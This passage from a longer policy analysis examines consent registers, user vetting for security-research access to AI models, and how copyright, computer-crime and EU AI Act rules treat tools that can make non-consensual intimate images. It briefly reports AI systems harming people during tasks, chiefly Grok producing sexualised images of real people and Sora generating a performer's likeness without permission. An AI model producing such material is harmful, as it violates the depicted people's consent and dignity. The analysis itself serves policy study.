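OpenAI built a register of this kind into its video generator Sora 2. A user could create a "cameo", a stored likeness with settings that controlled its use. Under the launch rules described in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora would block videos of real people who had not opted in through a cameo and would not make videos of public figures from text. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photos of realistic people.

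OpenAI treated a cameo as limited consent and ran extra filters on videos of real people to catch nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. In its own tests with prompts that included a real person's likeness, the filters stopped 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos and let through 97.6% of harmless ones.

Some people who had not joined the register still appeared in Sora 2 videos. The actor Bryan Cranston told his union that Sora 2 had produced clips with his face and voice without permission. Tom's Guide describes the launch policy for celebrities as an opt-out, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to change to an opt-in. An opt-out policy is hard to reconcile with the system card, in which OpenAI had already promised to block celebrities' likenesses. *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*, on the news site Particle.news, reports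 that OpenAI, the union, Cranston and several talent agencies later issued a joint statement committing Sora to an opt-in policy for performers.

An opt-in register is hard to enforce because, to refuse a video of someone who hasn't registered, the service must recognise that person without a reference picture. For uploads, a company can get round this by rejecting every photo of a realistic-looking person. It can't do the same for text prompts, because a user may describe an actor without naming him, and the model may have learned his face from its training data.

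When OpenAI began to accept photos of family and friends in March 2026, it went back to a tick-box for them.

### Satire, public figures, the dead and children

A rule requiring consent from the person depicted would let politicians block cartoons of themselves. Legislators and companies can make an exception for satire, but someone must then decide what counts, and some viewers can mistake a satirical fake speech for a real one. A visible label helps more here than consent does, because it tells viewers the speech is fake without blocking the satire.

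Speechify's treatment of public figures shows that a written rule may mean little. Its cloning tool makes users declare that they aren't submitting a celebrity's or politician's voice. But according to the federation, the company's blog advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for uses including pranks, and the complainants found no sign that Obama had agreed.

The dead can't consent, so a strict consent rule would forbid a documentary maker from animating any historical figure, however respectfully. After complaints about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI let estates ask it to block or remove a historical figure's likeness, Particle.news reports. That gives famous families some control but does less for people whose relatives have never heard of the tool. Relatives may also disagree with each other.

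Children can't validly agree to many uses, and a service can't easily tell whether an adult who claims to be a parent is one. OpenAI therefore relied on limits that applied regardless of consent. When its software detected a possible minor in an uploaded picture or a cameo, Sora applied tighter filters to the resulting videos. These filters presumably kept some parents from making harmless videos of their children, but no one's consent could justify sexual pictures of a child.

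### What a developer can learn about a user

Vetting covers several kinds of check, which developers usually combine:

- *Identity checks* link an account to a legal person. OpenAI's check for security researchers uses a contractor, Persona, and includes a government ID and signals such as the condition of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
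- *Approved purposes* are uses that the customer promises to keep to. OpenAI lets approved security researchers test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.
- *Account history* shows what a user has tried before. It could have helped against Grok's repeat abusers.
- *Payment records* help to identify users and to stop banned ones from coming back. In early November 2026 OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026).
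- *Output marks* connect a picture or recording to the service, and sometimes to the account, that made it.

SecurityBrief UK reports that every Sora video contained metadata in C2PA, an industry format for recording where a file came from, and that many had a moving watermark with the creator's name. OpenAI could also search its own records for a matching image or sound.

Suppose a woman reports a fake video of herself. The company reads the video's metadata or searches its stored videos to find the account that made it, then uses payment or identity records to find the user. But a screen recording loses the metadata, and the search works only if the company has kept the videos. If the account required only an email address, the company may be unable to identify the user.

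### How vetting lowers the odds of abuse

Vetting can help even when every user sends exactly the same request. Suppose 10,000 people want a model to write a working exploit for a software flaw, and 100 of them intend to misuse it. The words of the request don't distinguish them, so the odds of abuse are 1 to 99. The developer then introduces a check that 90% of honest applicants and 5% of abusers pass. Bayes' rule treats a pass as evidence:

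odds of abuse among approved users = 1/99 × 0.05/0.90 = 1/1,782

Five abusers and 8,910 honest people pass the check. Refusing all of them would be justified only if an abusive use did more than 1,782 times as much harm as an honest use does good. Before the check, that threshold was 99 times. The developer may therefore reasonably answer approved users and refuse everyone else.

The check turns away 990 honest people. However much paperwork the developer demands, the check is useful only because honest applicants pass much more often than abusers.

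### Vetted access for security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic give approved security professionals answers that they refuse to give the public. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specially for security research.

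The tiers differ in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access switches off the separate filters around the general model, but that model had learned to refuse such requests, so OpenAI had to train a separate model.

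Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
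| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply more evidence for the higher tiers. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks on staff. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, but a firm needs separate permission to use Claude for clients.

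Professional testers already have most of this evidence, such as contracts and certificates, for other reasons. An impostor would have to forge several documents that Anthropic can check against public registers, so honest applicants plausibly pass far more often than abusers.

By September 2026, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That figure measures demand, and the 95% completion rate measures how useful the model is to approved users. To judge the vetting, outsiders would need to know how many abusers applied, how many of them the companies approved and how many honest applicants the companies rejected.

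### Objections and replies

The privacy objection is that people must give a passport and a picture of their face to a company they may not trust. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports Anthropic's assurance that it won't train models on identity data. This answers one worry, but it doesn't protect people if the records are stolen. Anthropic also keeps data from people in the programme to look for misuse, and this data may include a tester's descriptions of a client's unrepaired flaws. Organisations with an exemption can avoid having their data kept, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control.

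Vetting also ends anonymity, which some researchers protect by working under pseudonyms because they expose the tools of governments or criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep these researchers' names from the public, but a court may order a company to hand them over. A separate organisation could check the documents and tell the developer only that the user had passed. Investigators would then need both organisations to identify an abuser, so researchers would be better protected, but it would take longer to trace abusers.

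Researchers without an institution have a stronger complaint. Anthropic lets them apply only for its lowest tier, so a freelance specialist can't get the exploit-writing access that a junior employee of an approved firm might have. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and people in some regions. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and both companies can reply that their ordinary models still help with much security work. That reply is weak for people who write exploits, because Blue access added little in OpenAI's test.

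Honest people can also fail these checks for reasons unrelated to their honesty. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had been in the programme since April. The user's work account couldn't meet the new security rules, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. Persona accepted the user's ID, but OpenAI refused access. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user lost access when a paid plan lapsed and then couldn't pass the check again. These are the users' own accounts, but OpenAI has admitted at least one error in its verification process. It apologised, removed access from the affected Blue users and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision.

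Account history can mislead too. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologized.

Stolen accounts make a bigger difference after vetting than before it, because few abusers remain among the approved users. In the example above, five abusers passed the check. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of the honest accounts, about nine more would get in and the odds of abuse would rise from 1 in 1,782 to about 1 in 636. OpenAI now requires individuals in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a small device that a thief would need as well as a password. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace the digital keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.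 These measures work against thieves, but they don't stop an approved user from lending the account to a friend. They also create a new risk for honest users, who OpenAI warns may lose their accounts permanently if they lose every sign-in method and recovery key.

### From a few thousand professionals to everyone

People who use an image editor for fun would be hard to vet because there are so many of them. If 5,000 professionals applied and each application took an hour, two or three reviewers could vet them in a year. If 200 million people applied and each application took ten minutes, vetting them in a year would take nearly 17,000 reviewers. A check that rejected 1% of honest applicants would shut out about 50 of the professionals, but about two million of the ordinary users.

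Software can check passports much faster than people can, but a passport contains very little evidence about what someone will do with a photograph. A man who wants to make a fake nude photo of his former girlfriend has a genuine ID, and no certificate or client reference distinguishes him from a man who wants to edit a photo of his dog. Identity checks for image tools would have to work mainly by making abusers afraid of getting caught.

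Age is a partial exception. Most of the identified suspects in South Korea's school deepfakes were minors, so admitting only verified adults might remove many abusers. The rule would also exclude every honest teenager, and a teenager determined to misuse the tool could borrow a parent's account.

Ordinary users also have less reason than testers to put up with a check. A tester will fill in forms for a tool that may save days of work. Someone who wants to restyle one holiday photo will probably close the app when it asks for a passport, while a fraudster who expects to earn thousands from a cloned voice may buy a stolen identity. The check could therefore raise the share of abusers among the tool's users.

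Developers can avoid some of this by checking people only when they ask for the risky function, as OpenAI does with voice copying.

Companies can also restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt a model directly. Anthropic lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and gives them a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't use the scanner to ask for an exploit. An image service could similarly offer a fixed set of edits, such as a new background or better lighting, with no text box where users could type instructions about a person's clothes.

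## What the law requires of tools that can do both

OpenAI and Speechify decided for themselves how strictly to filter pictures of people and whether to accept a tick-box as proof of consent, respectively. Since 2 December 2026, companies that offer image, video or voice tools in the EU have had to include adequate safeguards against non-consensual intimate material if people can predictably use the tools to make it. Courts and legislators had already devised legal tests for video recorders, file-sharing programs and hacking tools, but most of those tests require less of the toolmaker.

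### Copyright: the video recorder, Grokster and Cox

The best-known American test comes from *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Universal and Disney had sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some buyers used it to copy programmes without permission. The Court ruled that a company may sell copying equipment if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

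One such use, recording a programme to watch it later, was enough. The Court considered this lawful even without the copyright owner's permission. Some owners also welcomed home taping. Fred Rogers, for example, testified that it was a service to families. The two studios owned well below 10% of what was on television, and a ruling against Sony would have given them control over a machine that people also used to record programmes the studios didn't own.

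The Sony test doesn't require an estimate of how common abuse is. Under the blocking rule, a tool with 90% abusive use is much harder to defend than one with 1%, but both could pass the Sony test. The U.S. Supreme Court considered heavily abused products in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast distributed free file-sharing programs, and film and music companies showed that about 90% of the works available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The companies asked the Court to withdraw Sony's protection from any product that people use "principally" to infringe.

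The Court declined to set a proportion. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer worried that inventors couldn't predict how judges would weigh lawful against unlawful uses, and that a wrong guess could cost them up to $30,000 for each infringed work. He also thought copyright owners had other remedies. After record companies began suing individual downloaders in 2003, the number of Americans downloading music fell from about 35 million to 23 million. Victims of fake nudes usually have much less money for lawsuits than record companies do.

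The Court based its decision on intent instead. Under Grokster, anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses. The Court stressed three pieces of evidence. Both companies had pursued former users of Napster, an earlier service known for illegal music downloads. Neither had tried to develop filters. Both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the programs more. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts but called the unlawful objective "unmistakable".

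The lack of filters counted only as supporting evidence. According to a footnote, a company isn't liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product has substantial lawful uses. The EU has since adopted nearly the opposite rule for intimate images.

In March 2026, the Court made it even harder for copyright owners to hold companies liable for contributing to infringement. A jury had ordered the internet provider Cox to pay $1 billion because it kept serving subscribers whom copyright owners had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the justices unanimously overturned the verdict. A copyright owner must now prove that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not just that the company knew some customers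 would infringe.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. She thought internet providers would now have little reason to follow the copyright law that encourages them to cut off repeat offenders. A separate doctrine, vicarious liability, still applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. An appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online.

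If courts applied the Cox rule to image tools, a company could keep serving the nine users who accounted for a fifth of the confirmed Grok cases, provided it hadn't encouraged them. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over copyright infringement by their users. But a court might decide that the company made the picture itself, because a hosted image generator creates a new picture on the company's servers, unlike a video recorder, which copies what its owner plays.

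These cases also concern films and songs, and copyright doesn't protect a person's face. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's acts, it ordinarily says so expressly. The ruling doesn't stop legislators from imposing such liability for intimate images.

### Computer crime: tools made or sold for attacks

The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has express rules for hacking tools. Under Article 6, members must criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the person intends somebody to use it for such a crime. The article explicitly excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer, and members may opt out of much of the article.

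The treaty's explanatory report describes the wording as a compromise. Prosecutors could hardly ever have proved an offence limited to programs designed exclusively for crime. If the offence had covered every program a criminal might use, only intent would have separated it from ordinary trade. The drafters therefore required both that the program be designed primarily for crime and that the person have criminal intent. The 2013 export controls on intrusion software had no intent requirement, which is partly why they covered so many defenders.

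British law goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool intending that it be used for a computer crime, or "believing that it is likely to be used" for one. A supplier can therefore commit the offence even if they would prefer that nobody misused the tool.

"Likely" could mean that a particular customer will probably misuse a tool, or that at least one customer probably will. Suppose a company sells a password-testing program to 500 customers, each with a 1% chance of misusing it. Misuse by any particular customer is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will misuse it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. On the second reading, every popular security tool would be illegal to sell. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service reduces this risk by telling prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the tool primarily for crime, whether sellers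 offer it through legitimate channels, and how widely people use it lawfully.

The British offence also depends on what the seller believes. A company that studies its customers may discover that many are criminals, while one that never looks can more easily deny believing it. This makes little difference for a nudifier, because nobody could sell one without suspecting how people will use it. But a test based on belief would give companies that sell general image editors a reason to keep poor records. The EU avoids this problem by using a test of what a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

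### The EU ban, element by element

EU legislators added the ban to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), after Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images in January 2026. The regulation also postpones the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. The ban in Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate non-consensual intimate material, and the ban in Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that do the same with child sexual abuse material. The second ban applies regardless of consent, but it exempts people with a legal right to produce the material, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

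For adults, the prohibited material has several elements. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, says what each one includes.

| Element | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A credible face, voice or body, even in an absurd setting | Cartoons and physically impossible bodies |
| Identifiable person | Anyone whom others could recognise | Invented people |
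| Intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | Genitals, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts; sexual acts | Partial nudity that reveals none of these |
| No valid consent | Consent that is missing, pressured, vague or merely implied | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent |
| Generation or manipulation | New images, or edits that expose more or change the sexual activity | Changes to the background, contrast or brightness of an existing intimate image |

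The swimsuit request falls outside this definition if the swimsuit covers the listed body parts, whether or not the woman in the photo agreed. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok showed people in swimwear or underwear and would also fall outside it. Such pictures may still break other laws.

The ban's exception for harmless edits helps victims a little. Gemini and GPT sometimes refused requests to blur intimate pictures, but the ban gives companies no reason to refuse them, because blurring doesn't expose more of anyone.

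Article 5(1a) then limits who breaks the law. A provider may not offer a system in the EU if the following holds:

intended purpose OR (foreseeable and reproducible result AND no reasonable and adequate safeguards)

The result in question is the prohibited material. It is reproducible only if users can obtain it "without requiring significant technical modification", given the system's design, training and features. Nude images of almost anyone, produced with a six-word prompt, would count as reproducible, but one freak output from a strange prompt probably would not.

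A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. Someone who edits holiday photos with a badly protected tool hasn't broken it, and neither has someone who gets a nude picture by accident. A user who deliberately gets round a good filter to make the prohibited material has broken the rule, although the provider may have complied with it.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who uses a tool at home to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude is therefore probably subject to national criminal law rather than the Act's rules for deployers. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such fakes by June 2027. It doesn't require them to criminalise making a fake without publishing it.

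### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could use, including cleaned training data, refusal training, prompt checks, classifiers, usage restrictions and ways to detect and report abuse. It doesn't require all of them. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited result or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification.

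The article itself is stricter, requiring that safeguards "reliably prevent" the material. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so a regulator might not accept a filter that greatly reduces abuse but doesn't reliably prevent it. Even the low failure rate of OpenAI's filters for Images 2.5 might not be enough.

Because the standard refers to the state of the art, it compares a company's safeguards with what others have achieved. If most leading companies can block the six-word prompt, a company whose editor still carries it out can hardly claim that the problem is insoluble. The standard will become stricter as filters improve. A small developer may then need to match a filter that a much larger company spent years building, unless the regulator accepts a weaker one as reasonable for the small developer's system.

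The ban sets no limit on how many harmless edits a filter may block. A general image editor can comply by blocking all realistic nudity of identifiable people, including images people request of themselves. Given the size of the fines, many companies will probably do this.

Under Recital 12, a service built to make intimate pictures of real people should instead have suitable means to reliably collect and demonstrate consent from the person in the picture. A provider could therefore lawfully offer such a service, and an erotic performer could lawfully use it. A tick-box would hardly count as reliable, but a live face recording might. The recording would also create sensitive records that the service must protect under EU privacy law.

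### Four systems under the test

The table applies the test to the providers of four systems.

| System | Is the prohibited material its purpose? | Can users predictably make it without modifying the system? | Does the provider break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General image editor without filters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clothes try-on service | No | Not if it keeps intimate parts covered | No |
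| Open-weight model retrained to make nudes | Not for the original developer; yes for whoever retrained it | Only after the retraining | Probably only whoever retrained it |

A *nudifier* fails the test because of its purpose alone. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on what the provider writes in advertisements and instructions, much as advertising can prove inducement under Grokster. Renaming a nudifier "fun photo editor" and deleting the incriminating advertisements wouldn't help a seller, because the tool would still predictably produce nudes and lack safeguards. The second half of the test therefore covers tools that a narrow definition of "nudifier" would miss.

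A general image editor without filters fails the rule even if its maker never thought about nudity. The same editor would be safe under *Sony*, because it has plenty of lawful uses, and under *Cox*, because its maker didn't encourage abuse. AI Forensics' tests of tools on Hugging Face suggest that this part of the rule affects many products besides nudifiers.

The recital lists clothes try-on services as an example of a permitted use, provided that intimate parts stay covered or the person in the photo has explicitly consented to showing them. Google's tool excludes lingerie and swimwear, which is more than the ban requires. But a service that accepts pictures of any garment may expose intimate parts if somebody uploads a transparent dress, so it would need to check the finished picture.

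Open-weight models are the hardest case. Suppose a developer removes nude pictures from the training data and publishes the weights. Someone else then retrains the model on pornography, and a website offers the new version to the public. The original developer has a good defence because the published model could not make the prohibited material without significant modification, but whoever runs the website has none.

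The defence is weaker if the only safeguard was a filter like the one in early versions of Stable Diffusion, since deleting a few lines of code hardly seems significant. Much will depend on cases in between, such as a small add-on file that anyone can download and that teaches a model to generate nudity. Installing one takes minutes, but making one takes some skill, and the regulation doesn't specify whose effort counts.

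It is also unclear whether the ban covers the stranger who retrained the model. Under the AI Act, a system is on the market when somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A hobbyist who uploads a retrained model could argue that the upload was not a commercial activity. The hobbyist could also argue that the ban applies to AI systems, while the Act treats a model without an interface as a component of a system. A company that builds a paid nudifier from that model can't use either argument.

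### Is the standard too vague or too heavy?

Providers have to guess what "reasonable and adequate" means, and a wrong guess can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission published draft guidelines when the ban took effect and is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027, so companies must obey the rule for at least five weeks before the final guidelines are available.

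*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Markéta Gregorová, one of the Members of the European Parliament who worked on the law, as saying that most providers don't want such images and already have measures in place, so "the cost for these providers will be minimal". This is plausible for OpenAI or Google, which already run several layers of filters. It is less reassuring for a developer with no filters, and it doesn't account for the harmless edits that a cautious company will block.

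A fixed limit, such as five successes in 1,000 attempts, would be easier to follow, but it would quickly become outdated, and companies could tune their filters to the official test. The final guidelines could describe how to test a system and what kinds of failure matter without setting a permanent pass mark. Developers would then have something to show a regulator, and the standard could rise over time.

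Open-source developers have a more specific worry, because they can't update or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Recital 12 of the regulation partly addresses this. It states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing technical capabilities. If someone bypasses a safeguard, the provider has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. A company that hosts its model may have to monitor abuse, while a developer who publishes weights might only have to fix the next version and warn users.

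The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but the exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices. Export controls, by contrast, don't apply to publicly available software. Under the Act, an open-source developer therefore has to put most of its safeguards in place before release, while it can still clean the data and train the model to refuse. AlgorithmWatch's proposal would have protected developers more by moving liability to whoever removes a safeguard.

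Some critics consider the ban too narrow. Soares reports that Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, thinks requiring a person to be identifiable sets too high a threshold for victims. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, gives the example of fake pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which may feel like a serious violation but show no intimate parts. Semenzin also wants whoever makes or shares an image to prove that they had consent. The regulation partly does this by making specialised services collect proof of consent, but it doesn't put the burden of proof on the user in every dispute with a victim.

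*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of MEPs, calls for the ban to cover both misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which link to nudifiers from pages about named people. The ban doesn't apply to a gateway site that provides no AI system, however obvious the site's purpose.

Enforcement is also a problem. In June, according to Soares, only eight member states had designated an authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on products, and most of those authorities still lacked powers under national law. Italy and Denmark were among the few exceptions. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said that her office had the skills to act but not yet the legal power. When the ban began to apply, the Commission said that national authorities and its own AI Office would enforce it, and that people could complain to them or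 go directly to court.

The fines may also put the most pressure on the wrong companies. The AI Act limits fines for small and medium-sized firms to the *lower* of the two maximums, so a nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000, and it may be hard to find. A large company with a general image editor risks billions if its filters are inadequate, so the ban gives it much more reason to act, although the nudifier probably does more harm per user. Regulators can also order a prohibited system off the market, which would hurt the small company more than the fine if they can reach it.

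Recital 14 of the regulation lists limits on the ban that help defend it against free-speech objections. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes depictions they agreed to, and requires general tools to have reasonable rather than perfect safeguards. Minnesota's nudification law appears to lack both the exception for consent and the reasonable-safeguards standard. If American courts strike that law down, the state's legislators could try a version closer to the European one, though judges may still find it too broad.

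### Acting on the picture instead of the tool

The main American federal law, the Take It Down Act, regulates the publishing and hosting of intimate images, not the tools that make them. It became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to give people a way to report such images, and must remove them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

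The duty applies to websites and apps that offer a forum for users' content. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to make the reporting process clear and conspicuous, and suggests giving each request a number so victims can track it.

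In a removal request, the woman in the picture can say that she didn't agree, which is information that filters lack. Honest users lose very little under a rule based on such requests, because nobody has to guess their intentions. But some people may report lawful pictures they dislike, and a platform with 48 hours to decide may remove those pictures to be safe.

The victim has to find the picture first. By then her classmates may have seen it, and a search for identical copies may miss altered ones. The Act also doesn't cover a picture that its maker keeps private, unless someone threatens to publish it in order to intimidate, coerce or extort. Shultz and colleagues raise the same objections to the EU's older rules on platforms, which depend on victims' reports and don't even set a fixed deadline for removal. They would rather judge the law by how much abuse it prevents than by how many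 pictures platforms take down.

Britain has combined several approaches. In February 2026 it became an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, so a person can break the law without publishing anything. The government had announced in December 2025 that it would also ban creating and supplying nudification tools. The following month it said it would do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, and described the targets as tools designed to make intimate images without consent. It later used the same bill to require platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. By October, Shultz and colleagues counted that removal duty among newly enacted rules. Offences in a British act often take effect later than the act itself, on a date ministers choose.

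The British approach, like the Budapest Convention's, depends on what a tool was designed to do. This works for a website that advertises undressed images of classmates. But an image editor that undresses people only because nobody added a filter wasn't designed for that purpose, so its maker would probably avoid liability. Britain would then have to rely on the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom has warned limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots.

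The laws therefore differ greatly in how they treat an unfiltered general image editor. The first three rows of the table apply the laws' tests only by analogy, since those laws concern copyright and computer crime.

| Rule | What decides the outcome | Result for the editor's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Sony, Grokster and Cox | Encouraging unlawful use, or tailoring the service to it | Not liable |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Criminal design and criminal intent | Not liable |
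| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Intending misuse, or believing it likely | Depends on what the maker believes |
| EU ban | Purpose, or foreseeable misuse without adequate safeguards | Liable |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Whether users can nudify an image with the tool | Liable, but a court has put the law on hold |
| Take It Down Act | Publishing an image or threatening to, or failing to remove it | Not liable, unless the maker publishes the images or runs a platform that ignores requests |
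| British ban on nudification tools | What the tool is designed to do | Probably not liable |

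## Does one gate matter when others offer the same function?

An image editor that complies with the EU ban will refuse to undress the person in a photo, but the user can try another site a minute later. How much abuse the refusal prevents depends on how many users give up rather than switch sites.

### Marginal risk in six steps

If abusers can switch tools, a gate should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk a tool adds beyond what other available tools already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating this risk for open-weight models and applies them to intimate deepfakes.

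| Step | Question | Answer for intimate deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups sexualise photos of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | What could they do without open models? | Use Photoshop or face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Platforms can remove known images, but the software runs on home computers |
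| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can retrain them to depict a particular person, and people without skills can then use the result |
| 5. New defences | How easily can others respond? | Nobody can recall the general models, but websites can stop distributing versions tailored for abuse |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | People will keep misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer |

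Narayanan and Kapoor based their contrast between intimate images and automated searches for software flaws on this analysis. The low risk rating for software flaws depended partly on defenders having the same tools, and it came two years before Claude Mythos Preview. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step of the framework incomplete. The framework estimates risk but doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it has no step for weighing the benefits.

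The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, adopted the same test in 2024. Its *Societal Risks and Well-Being* found that open models increase the risk of intimate and child abuse imagery compared with older technology and closed models, because people can use them to make large amounts of it quickly. It also noted that the fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

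How much a new tool seems to add depends heavily on what it is compared with. An image generator adds a great deal to Photoshop, but the next open model may seem to add little to Stable Diffusion, which anyone has been able to download since 2022. OpenAI used a similar comparison to justify its last release of GPT-2.

Evidence from Flux, an open image model released in August 2024, suggests that a better tool can increase abuse even when an older one is available. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share customised image generators. Uploads jumped the month Flux came out and reached almost 2,400 in December. Some uploaders would otherwise have customised Stable Diffusion, an older model, but total uploads also rose.

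Grok's image editor has since complicated the comparison between open and closed models. xAI hosted the editor and could have blocked the requests, but Grok still posted a huge number of sexualised images. A closed model with weak filters and a built-in audience can evidently add more abuse than many open models.

### The share that moves

Suppose a gate stops 100,000 abusive uses, and the people behind 30% of them succeed with another tool. The gate has then prevented 70,000:

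abusive uses prevented = abusive uses stopped × (1 − moving share)

These numbers are invented, and the important unknown is the share of abusive uses that would move to other tools. If that share were 95%, the same gate would prevent only 5,000 abusive uses.

Honest users can move too. Let m be the moving share among abusers and n the moving share among honest users. If people who move get the same result elsewhere, the blocking rule becomes:

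p(1 − m)H > (1 − p)(1 − n)B

When 1% of requests are abusive and no blocked users switch to another tool, blocking is justified if an abusive use does more than 99 times as much harm as an honest use does good. If 30% of abusers switch and no honest users do, the threshold rises to about 141 times. If 30% of both groups switch, it falls back to 99. Other tools therefore weaken the case for a gate only if abusers switch more readily than honest users. Honest users can switch too, since someone who wants to restyle a holiday photo can usually find another editor.

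The next tool may also do more harm. A man who can't get a bikini picture from a general editor may go to a nudifier and get a nude. If 30% of abusive uses move to another tool and each then does twice as much harm, the gate's benefit falls from the equivalent of 70,000 abusive uses to 40,000. If more than 50% move, the gate increases total harm.

### What abusers can move to

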